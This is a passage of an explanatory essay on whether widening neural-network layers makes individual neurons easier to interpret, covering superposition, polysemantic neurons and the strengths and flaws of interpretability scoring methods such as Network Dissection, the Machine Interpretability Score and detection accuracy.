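# Does making neural networks wider make their individual neurons easier to interpret?

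## Neurons, width and features

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers and outputs a single number, its activation. The number of neurons in a layer is the layer's width. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. If each neuron stood for something a person could name, they could hope to do this by examining the neurons one at a time.

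Some neurons represent something people can name. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one orientation, and another that responds to dog heads whichever way the dog faces. But the same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no subtle property common to all of them. Neurons in language models seem harder to interpret. According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations that captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons (under 2 percent) in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Mixed meanings also multiply across connections. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection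 between them amounts to 25 connections.

The usual explanation for mixed neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, is that the network has too few neurons. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 forms a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads the car signal in the next layer over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They guessed that this frees neurons for more important tasks. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this shortage account the "classic origin story" of mixed neurons. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, ran experiments on very small networks and tentatively reached a similar view, that models mix features to cope with having too few neurons for their task. If that is right, a wider layer should need less mixing, and its neurons should be easier to interpret.

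### What a neuron computes

A standard neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function φ:

h = φ(w · x + b)

Here x is the incoming list (a vector), w the neuron's weights and b its bias. The simplest common choice of φ is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Many recent models use gated neurons instead, which Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, write as a product of two such sums, only one of which goes through the activation function:

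h = φ(g · x + c) × (v · x + b)

The second factor can be negative, so a gated neuron's output can be positive or negative, whereas a ReLU neuron's output is never negative.

A multilayer perceptron layer, or MLP layer, is a set of such neurons that all take the same input vector, followed by a second set of weights that turns their activations back into a vector of the original length. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate MLP layers with attention layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while MLP layers work on each position separately. The network keeps a vector at every position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector.

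Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, describe an MLP neuron by two vectors. Its key is the input pattern that activates it, and its value is what it adds to the residual stream when active. Leaving aside the sparsity rule that they impose on top, and the biases, the layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out φ(V_in x)

where the keys are the rows of V_in and the values are the columns of V_out. So there are two things to understand about any neuron, namely which inputs activate it and what it then does to the output. A description of the first can be accurate and still leave the second open.

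*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for places where something like an activation function singles out a particular set of axes. An activation function does this because it acts on each neuron's number separately. Each entry of the residual stream is also a single number, but it is not a neuron, because nothing there makes one set of axes better than another. The paper's example is word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. One could apply an invertible linear transformation to all of those vectors, undo it in the weights that come next, and have an identical model with completely different entries in its vectors.

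Convolutional networks, the older standard for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. This produces a grid of activations called a channel, which researchers count as one neuron because all its activations come from the same weights. The weights that link one neuron to another also form a small grid. Olah and colleagues found that in the 5 × 5 grid linking an early curve detector in InceptionV1 to a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights trace out a curve.

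### Four meanings of "bigger"

A bigger model may have wider MLP layers, a longer residual stream vector, more layers, or more parameters (weights and biases) in total. Here, width means only the number of neurons in an MLP layer. For transformers, a convenient measure is the width multiplier, which is that number divided by the length of the vector that enters the layer.

The calculations below start from one of the models that Korznikov and colleagues trained, which has five layers, a vector of 256 numbers and a width multiplier of 4. They double one quantity at a time and count only the weights in the MLP layers.

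| Change | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all | MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 5,120 | 2.6 million |
| Width multiplier from 4 to 8 | 2,048 | 10,240 | 5.2 million |
| Vector length from 256 to 512 | 2,048 | 10,240 | 10.5 million |
| Layers from 5 to 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 5.2 million |

All three changes double the number of neurons in the model, but they affect sharing differently. Raising the multiplier gives each layer more neurons while the incoming vector stays the same length. Lengthening the vector also adds neurons, but a longer vector can carry more information into the layer, so the layer may need more neurons too. Adding layers doesn't change sharing in the existing layers unless some of their work moves elsewhere. Parameter count doesn't distinguish a wider model from a deeper one, since the second and fourth rows have the same number of weights.

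Vector length, depth and parameter count tend to rise together within a model family, so comparing a small model with a large one usually reveals little about the effect of width. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the vector length at 256 and the depth at five layers while varying the multiplier from 1 to 64, which gave 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer.

### Features, mixed neurons and superposition

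A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "past tense" or "dog snout". The field has not agreed on a more precise definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and wrote with one in mind, which roughly says that something is a feature if a large enough network would have a neuron dedicated to it. We can't use this definition to test whether width makes neurons easier to interpret, because it guarantees that the answer is "yes" for a large enough network.

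The looser definition also has a drawback, because people must decide what counts as a property. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The value along this direction rises when the system is warmer and also when two separated gases mix. Not recognizing entropy as a single property, the researcher concludes that the direction tracks two unrelated things.

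A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemantic neurons from the wider class of "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to many different types of feature. A neuron that responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right is not polysemantic, because one short description fits both, but a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts is, because no short description fits both.

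A dead neuron never, or almost never, activates on the data used to test it. Korznikov and colleagues set the threshold at an activation frequency below one in a million. Dead neurons count towards a layer's nominal width but don't reduce how much features have to share neurons.

Superposition is a claim about how a layer stores its features. In the picture that Elhage and colleagues use, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which has one dimension per neuron. If feature i has strength f_i and direction w_i, the layer's activations are

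h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_n w_n

A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, so an active feature looks slightly like its neighbours. This effect is called interference, and the layer's features are said to be in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that some decoder can read each feature back to a stated accuracy. Without this requirement, any set of overlapping directions would qualify.

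Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. If features outnumber neurons, as they do in superposition, and every feature activates at least one neuron, then some neuron must respond to two or more features. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, because a neuron can respond to several features even when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

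### Four features in two neurons and in four

Four example features of a sentence are that it is in French, mentions a dog, is in the past tense, and contains a date. Each is either present (1) or absent (0). The table shows the activations each feature produces on its own in three possible layers, whose neurons can output negative numbers. When several features are present, the activations are the sum of their rows.

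| Feature | Two neurons | Four neurons, aligned | Four neurons, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| Dog | (−1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| Past tense | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
| Date | (0, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

With two neurons, French and dog share the first: French pushes it up and dog pushes it down, or the reverse. If only one is present, a later layer can use the sign to distinguish them. If both are present, they cancel, and the neuron gives the same output as for a sentence that is neither French nor about a dog. If each feature appears independently in one sentence out of a hundred, both appear together in one out of ten thousand, which may be rare enough to justify storing twice as many features as there are neurons. Storing features this way is called superposition, and it makes both neurons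 polysemantic.

Doubling the width gives each feature in the aligned layer its own neuron, so there is no interference and all four neurons are readable. People who expect width to help have this outcome in mind.

The rotated layer can hold as many features as the aligned layer without losing information, because its four directions are also perpendicular and of length one. If a French sentence mentions a dog, the activations are (1, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying them by the French row entry by entry and adding the results gives ½ + 0 + ½ + 0 = 1, so French is present. The dog row also gives 1. The past-tense row gives ½ + 0 − ½ − 0 = 0, and so does the date row. A later layer can do this calculation without error using ordinary weights.

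Doubling the width has removed the superposition completely, but there are still no readable neurons. The first neuron responds equally to all four features, so an activation of 1 means only that two of them are present. Each of the other three goes up for two features and down for the other two. Shi and colleagues make the same point with two features and a 45-degree rotation, which is why they define superposition by the directions of features instead of the responses of neurons.

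The example needs negative activations. If all the entries are zero or positive, two directions can be perpendicular only when no neuron has a nonzero entry in both, so a layer with perpendicular features has unmixed neurons. This restriction applies to ReLU neurons, at least in this simple form, but not to gated neurons. ReLU neurons can still look mixed for a related reason. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a small ReLU network that multiplies two independent numbers x and y. A natural method is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first, which leaves xy. The problem has only two dimensions, so the network has enough space, but anyone who looks for an "x neuron" will find neurons that respond to both numbers. One could fairly reply that x + y and x − y are the real features here, and that the neurons aren't mixed.

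The rotated layer shows that having enough neurons does not guarantee that each one represents a single feature, but it does not show how much of the mixing in real networks arises this way. According to the same essay, rotation is a doubtful explanation for the clearest cases in language models, where one neuron responds strongly to things that are almost certainly unrelated, and superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the mixing researchers see. The activation function also gives training some tendency to align features with neurons.

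### Three versions of the question

Whether widening a layer makes its neurons easier to interpret can depend on whether we measure the number of interpretable neurons or their fraction. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons contains 200 that a person can interpret, and a retrained version with 4,000 neurons contains 400. The number has doubled, but the fraction has fallen from 20% to 10%. Something similar happens in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, where the number of monosemantic neurons keeps rising with width, while their fraction peaks at one neuron per feature.

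The question could mean whether widening raises the average interpretability score, which measures how well an explanation of a neuron predicts its behaviour, or whether it raises the number of neurons that pass some threshold of readability. Dead neurons can complicate both, since the average depends on whether one includes them.

Neither version accounts for how much each neuron matters. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks with a single layer of 4,096 neurons on data that fell into 25 clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the answer. When the neurons used GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU, about 431 of them accounted for 99.9 percent of the total importance. By their figures, roughly 150 of those had weights that matched a single cluster and also drew more than half of their activation energy from it. That is under 4 percent of the layer, but more than a third of the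 431 important neurons.

The third version of the question is what share of the network's behaviour the readable neurons explain. One way to measure this is to switch off every neuron outside a chosen set, called a circuit, and see how much of the original behaviour remains. Korznikov and colleagues gave the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" to a transformer that allowed only a few neurons to be active at once, and found that 11 neurons were enough to keep 95 percent of the probability the full model gave to "eat". A higher count of readable neurons helps someone who wants to find a neuron that detects the past tense, regardless of the rest of the layer. Someone who wants to know everything a network might do needs the readable neurons to explain a larger share of its behaviour, and that share can stay low even in a layer with thousands of them if most of the computation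 runs through the others.

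## How a neuron's interpretability is scored

To compare narrow and wide layers, researchers score how interpretable each neuron is. Several scoring methods exist, and the choice can change which network scores higher. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that 19 published methods all compare a neuron's activation on each input in a test set with how well that input fits a proposed explanation, such as "dog". The methods differ in where these two sets of values come from and in how they turn them into a score.

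One example is a neuron that activates on pets, tested on six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating images that the explanation covers. Precision is the share of covered images that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both activate the neuron and are covered by the explanation, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions.

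| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet". Only IoU scores "pet", the correct answer, above the others. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks. One randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, and the other adds extra labels. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Of the 18 metrics they tried, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the area under the precision-recall curve, and F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They consider passing necessary for a reliable metric, but not sufficient.

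### Overlap with labelled image regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used IoU to score the channels of image networks. They merged several existing datasets into one, called Broden, which has labels for more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. The method then treats each channel as an attempt to outline each concept:

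1. Run the network on every image and find the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions.
2. Scale the channel's grid of activations up to the size of the image and mark every pixel above that level.
3. Over the whole dataset, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that are either.

If the result exceeds 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for the concept. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, so ten dog detectors add only one to the total.

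The 0.04 cut-off is lenient. Suppose a channel marks 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 2,000, and 200 pixels are in both sets. The IoU is 200/2,800, or about 0.07, so the channel passes even though four-fifths of what it marks is something else. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. A channel that clears the cut-off for both cats and cars counts as a detector only for the concept with the higher IoU, so the score doesn't show that it responds to both.

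The score also depends on Broden's vocabulary, since a channel gets no credit for detecting something Broden has no label for. Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels by showing people the 15 image patches that most strongly activated each channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and asking whether the label described most of them. Among channels that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few words for simple colours and textures. Even this check is lenient, because asking whether a label fits the top patches measures only recall, so a broad label like "animal" would pass as easily as "pet".

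Network Dissection does measure whether concepts align with individual neurons. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation, as in the four-neuron example above, to a layer of 256 channels, the number of unique detectors fell by 80 percent.

### Choosing between two images

People can also judge a unit without a fixed list of concepts. In the two-choice task, a participant sees some images that strongly activate a unit and some that activate it weakly, then says which of two new images activates it strongly. Random guessing is correct 50 percent of the time. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) provides more than 130,000 responses to this task, each with the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time.

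The task measures how well people can predict which images activate a neuron, not whether the neuron has one meaning. For example, a neuron might respond to both cat faces and car fronts. A participant who sees both among the strongly activating images, and plain skies among the weak ones, can easily tell that a new car front will activate the neuron more than a new sky. The neuron therefore gets a high score even though it is polysemantic.

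A participant can also succeed by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with a control experiment on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which contain little or no information about what the unit detects. Participants should then have been guessing, but they scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials, 95 percent interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 trials, interval 51.3 to 55.9). They could apparently use the weakly activating images to work out what the unit did not respond to.

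The two models have different baselines, and subtracting them reverses which model looks more interpretable. With the normal explanations, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 percent. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32.

Another reasonable correction is to divide the gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible, instead of using the gain itself. This gives 23/40, or 0.575, for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4, or 0.569, for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the original three-point lead was meaningless than that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable. The same problem could affect a comparison of widths if people find it easier to eliminate wrong answers in one network than in another.

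The general remedy is to measure how well people do without a useful explanation and report the gain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines this as explanation utility:

utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Colin and colleagues dropped the two choices and asked participants either to click on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active or to write a description of the feature. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders, not individual neurons. Participants' confidence was also recorded, but it was a poor guide to performance. Of six models, DINOv2 had the highest average confidence in the description task and the lowest score in the clicking task.

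### The Machine Interpretability Score

Human experiments are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants in the two-choice task with a measure of image similarity. Let E⁺ be a set of strongly activating images, E⁻ a set of weakly activating ones, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two new images. The similarity between an image q and a set E is the average

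s(q, E) = mean of f(q, e) over all images e in E

where f is DreamSim, a similarity function that its developers tuned to match human judgements of which images look alike. For each new image, the method calculates how much closer it is to the strong set than to the weak set:

Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

The probability of choosing correctly is p = σ(α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The Machine Interpretability Score, or MIS, averages this probability over N tasks with different images:

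MIS = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Zimmermann and colleagues used 20 tasks per unit. They fitted α, which controls how confident the choices are, to 5 percent of the units with human scores, and report a value of 0.16. DreamSim similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ by 0.16 could never give a probability above about 0.66. They presumably divided by 0.16 instead. In that case, if q⁺ has similarity 0.45 to the strong set and 0.30 to the weak set, while q⁻ has 0.28 and 0.43, then Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ is 0.30 and p is σ(0.30/0.16), or about 0.87.

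The MIS agrees well with human scores, with a correlation of 0.80 across individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only 0.82, because each human score comes from only about 30 participants and so contains some luck. They also used the MIS to predict how well people would do on new units. From the units nobody had yet tested in GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to do the task. People did best on the units with a high MIS and worst on those with a low MIS, and the correlation between the MIS and human scores was 0.85.

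This agreement supports using the MIS as a substitute for the human task, but the MIS has the same faults as the task. Its formula uses the weakly activating images, as a participant can, so elimination can raise the score. A unit with two meanings can score well for the same reason that the cat-and-car neuron does. Images can also match for superficial reasons. An untrained ResNet-50 scores above chance, and the images that activate its units seem to have mostly colour in common.

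Its advantage is that it can score far more units than studies with human participants can. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, and they estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the variation came from a group of units near the chance level of 0.5. A network's average can therefore rise because it has fewer units near chance, even if its other units are no easier to interpret.

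### Explaining and simulating neurons in language models

In text there is no picture to show, so the explanation is usually a short phrase. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write and test such phrases for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe the procedure:

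1. **Explain.** Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text, take the 20 that activate the neuron most, and give them to GPT-4 with the activations. GPT-4 writes a short explanation.
2. **Simulate.** Give a separate instance of GPT-4 the explanation and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token (a word or part of a word).
3. **Compare.** Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

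If a_t is the actual activation at token t, â_t the predicted one, and ā and m their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a_t − ā)(â_t − m) / √[Σ(a_t − ā)² · Σ(â_t − m)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship with them. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in activations that the predictions account for, so a correlation of about 0.71 accounts for half of it.

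Most neurons scored poorly, and the average in layer 10 was 0.147. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. A low score can mean either that the neuron is hard to explain or that GPT-4 explained it poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. But GPT-4's poor explanations probably don't fully account for the low scores. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain well, and these averaged 0.718. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the directions because the search selected them for high scores.

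The score also depends on the choice of text. Neurons are active so rarely that a random sample may contain few activations, so Bills and colleagues often mixed strongly activating texts with random ones. A simulator can then raise its score by telling the two kinds of text apart, without knowing which token activates the neuron. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how high a score this alone could give for 400 of the neurons. GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160, while assigning every token the true average activation of its text gave 0.288.

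Because this benchmark uses the neuron's real activations, it gives the highest score possible for predictions that ignore tokens, but it isn't a practical alternative to an explanation. A good explanation can also get credit for identifying the right texts. Chen shows that the level of a score is a poor measure of how much the explanation contributed, but doesn't show that published rankings are wrong.

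### What the top activations hide

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of these explanations, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with the best scores (at least 0.8). They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a neuron responds to everything its explanation describes, and whether it responds to anything else. For the first test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, and the researchers put them into sentences to see whether the neuron responded. For the second, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the explanation. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. So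 about a third of the things an explanation described did not activate the neuron, and about half of the things that activated it did not fit the explanation. For example, GPT-4 had explained one neuron as responding to "days of the week". It was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

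Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. This is weak evidence against the score, since all 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, and any correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. The low precision and recall are stronger evidence because they show that even the top-scoring explanations were often wrong.

The sampling makes this possible. According to Huang and colleagues, the original score used ten texts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but it can still get a perfect score unless "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness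 in general. Correlation passes both of their checks on a full dataset but fails when researchers calculate it on a mixture of highest-activating and random inputs.

Explanations based on top activations can also be too narrow. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that an explainer that sees only the strongest examples tends to write concise, specific explanations that describe those examples well but fail on the rest. This is a serious problem when looking for polysemantic neurons, because a neuron that responds strongly to cats and weakly to cars may have only cats in its top 20 images. Sampling across the whole range of activations includes the cars, but Paulo and colleagues found that it sometimes led to explanations too vague to be useful.

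Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identified neurons that affected the model's behaviour. They used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activations of chosen neurons with their values from a prompt about 2000, and checked whether the model answered 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, though numbers were an exception. Choosing neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant tokens worked much better. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

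Bills and colleagues had proposed a score that does take the output into account. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions change, as a fraction of the change from replacing them with the neuron's average activation:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

A score of 1 means the simulation preserves the neuron's effect completely, and 0 means it does so no better than a constant would. Because calculating this score takes a lot of compute, most of the scoring used correlation instead.

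### Detection accuracy

Recent work on language models often uses an easier test called detection scoring, which Paulo and colleagues introduced. A model reads the explanation and some pieces of text, then predicts which pieces activate the neuron. It doesn't need to identify the token responsible or predict how strongly the neuron activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the cost saving at about 150-fold, partly because this pipeline uses open-source models.

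Korznikov and colleagues used detection to score neurons in the models with different width multipliers described above. For each of 100 randomly sampled neurons, GPT-4o-mini described the texts that activated the neuron most strongly, then used the description to classify 20 new texts by whether they activated it. Ten of these texts did, and were sampled in proportion to the strength of the activation. The other ten did not. The score is the share of texts classified correctly, averaged over the neurons. Random guessing gives 0.5.

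Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50 on average, so a score of 0.60, or 12 correct answers out of 20, is only two answers better than chance. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 increases accuracy by one-sixth but doubles the margin over chance. The 95 percent intervals in Korznikov and colleagues' results are about 0.1 wide, so small differences between networks of different widths could easily be noise.

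Detection also often fails to penalize explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but ten texts on which the feature is inactive will probably not contain "stop" at all, so the score doesn't drop. Choosing inactive texts that closely resemble the active ones would make the test harder.

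The test also underrates some neurons that have simple effects but complicated inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that makes the model produce words about reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how repeatable these scores are in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They repeatedly scored sparse autoencoder features from two language models, changing the source of the text, the random sample of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Detection was the most stable of the four scores they tried. Its average for one model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. But when they only drew new examples from the same source, stable differences between features accounted for just 18 percent of the variance in one model and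 7 percent in the other. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another little more than they would by chance. Neurons may behave differently from these features, but the results suggest that a layer's average score is more reliable than a list of its most readable neurons.

### Scoring mixture directly

None of the scores so far asks whether a neuron has several meanings. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, designed one that does, and tried it on ResNet-50. For each channel, they collect the 50 image patches with the highest activations, convert them into vectors with CLIP (a model trained to match images with text), and sort these into two to five clusters. They then measure how well separated the clusters are (S), how closely they match the dataset's class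 labels (Q), and how clearly each cluster matches one text description (D). Each measurement becomes a number between 0 and 1 through comparison with randomized data, with 0.5 for a chance result, and the index is the product:

PSI = S × Q × D

A high value may not mean, as it should, that the channel responds to several distinct things. To get the chance level for S, Gupta and Kumar rotate all 50 vectors together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters should be just as well separated after rotation as before, and S should be close to 0.5 for almost any channel. The index would then depend mainly on Q and D. Those could be high for a dog-head detector whose top patches fall into neat groups by breed, even though such a neuron is multifaceted, not polysemantic. The index also misses any meaning that produces weaker activations, because it uses only the top 50 patches.

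*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes a similar approach, measuring separately how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether they contain several distinct meanings. This is useful because a neuron can be hard to describe even when it doesn't mix several meanings, as with the entropy direction in the previous section.

### Counts, shares and averages

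Even if every neuron could be scored perfectly, the number of readable neurons can rise while their share falls, as in the previous section, and dead neurons complicate the comparison further. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons has 60 readable ones, and a retrained version with 300 neurons has 120. The count doubles, but the share falls from 60 to 40 percent. Suppose also that each readable neuron has a detection score of 0.9, every other neuron scores 0.5, and 100 neurons in the wide layer are dead.

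| | Narrow layer | Wide layer, all neurons | Wide layer, without dead neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Readable neurons | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Share readable | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Average score | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

For the same pair of networks, one could report that widening doubled the number of readable neurons, cut their share by a third, or made no difference to the average live neuron. If 150 neurons in the wide layer were dead instead of 100, the readable share of the live ones would be 80 percent, and the wide layer would look better than the narrow one on that measure too. Leaving out dead neurons makes sense if the goal is to describe the working ones, but a layer's average can then rise just because unreadable neurons die.

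The main studies differ in how they treat units that are constant or detect nothing. Bau and colleagues count unique detectors, so channels that detect nothing don't affect the result. Zimmermann and colleagues average over units but leave out those with constant activations, because they have no behaviour to understand. If a tenth of a layer's units were constant and the rest averaged 0.90, including the constant ones at the chance level of 0.5 would lower the average to 0.86. That drop of 0.04 is more than a third of the range between the best and worst of the 835 models. For language models, the correlation is undefined for a constant neuron because the formula divides by zero, and a neuron that is never active can't supply the ten active texts that detection needs. Researchers have to leave such neurons out or assign them a score by convention.

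Whether a neuron counts as dead also depends on the test text. Paulo and colleagues ran a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features on ten million tokens of web text, split into pieces of 256 tokens, and 15 percent of the features were never active. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, 5 percent were never active. On text closer to the training data, only 1 percent were never active, even with 256-token pieces. Changing the test text can therefore change an average over live units by changing which units are included.

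Noisy scores can also inflate counts of readable neurons. With 20 texts per neuron, a model that guesses at random gets at least 14 right about 5.8 percent of the time. If a neuron counts as readable at an accuracy of 0.7 or higher, a layer of 1,000 unreadable neurons will appear to contain about 58 readable ones, and a layer of 4,000 about 230. The count quadruples with width, while the share stays at 5.8 percent and the average accuracy at 0.5. Using a count to show that widening helped therefore requires either many more texts per neuron or a correction for lucky guesses.

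## The argument that more neurons means less sharing

The argument that a wider layer should be easier to interpret has five premises:

1. A task involves more useful features than the layer has neurons.
2. Because of this shortage, the network lets features share neurons.
3. Extra neurons remove the need to share.
4. Training gives the freed features neurons of their own.
5. The number of features the network learns grows more slowly than its width.

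If all five premises are true, widening a layer raises the fraction of its neurons that respond to one feature. Premise 5 is needed because if a layer with twice as many neurons also learns twice as many features, each feature has no more room than before. The next section examines premise 4, which concerns what training does with spare room.

Most of the evidence on the other premises comes from toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data. Researchers choose the features, so they can check which ones each neuron responds to without explanations or scores.

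### How many features a task has

Nobody has counted the useful features of a real task, and it is hard to see how anyone could without an agreed definition of a feature. The argument that layers have too few neurons to give each useful feature its own rests on how many rare things large models have information about. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. If every such person, place and product is a useful feature, a layer with a few thousand neurons can't have a neuron for each.

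This is plausible for language models, but it isn't true of every network. The layer Abedsoltan and colleagues studied had 4,096 neurons for 25 clusters of data. Unless each cluster involves more than 160 features, a shortage of neurons can't explain any mixing in that layer.

### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out what a network does when it has too little room. It compresses n features into a shorter list of m numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

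h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the feature values, and column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Wᵀ contains the same weights with rows and columns swapped. Each feature is absent (0) with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the loss, a measure of error summed over all examples and features:

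L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. The model takes for granted that features outnumber dimensions, so it can test the consequences of a shortage but not whether real networks have one.

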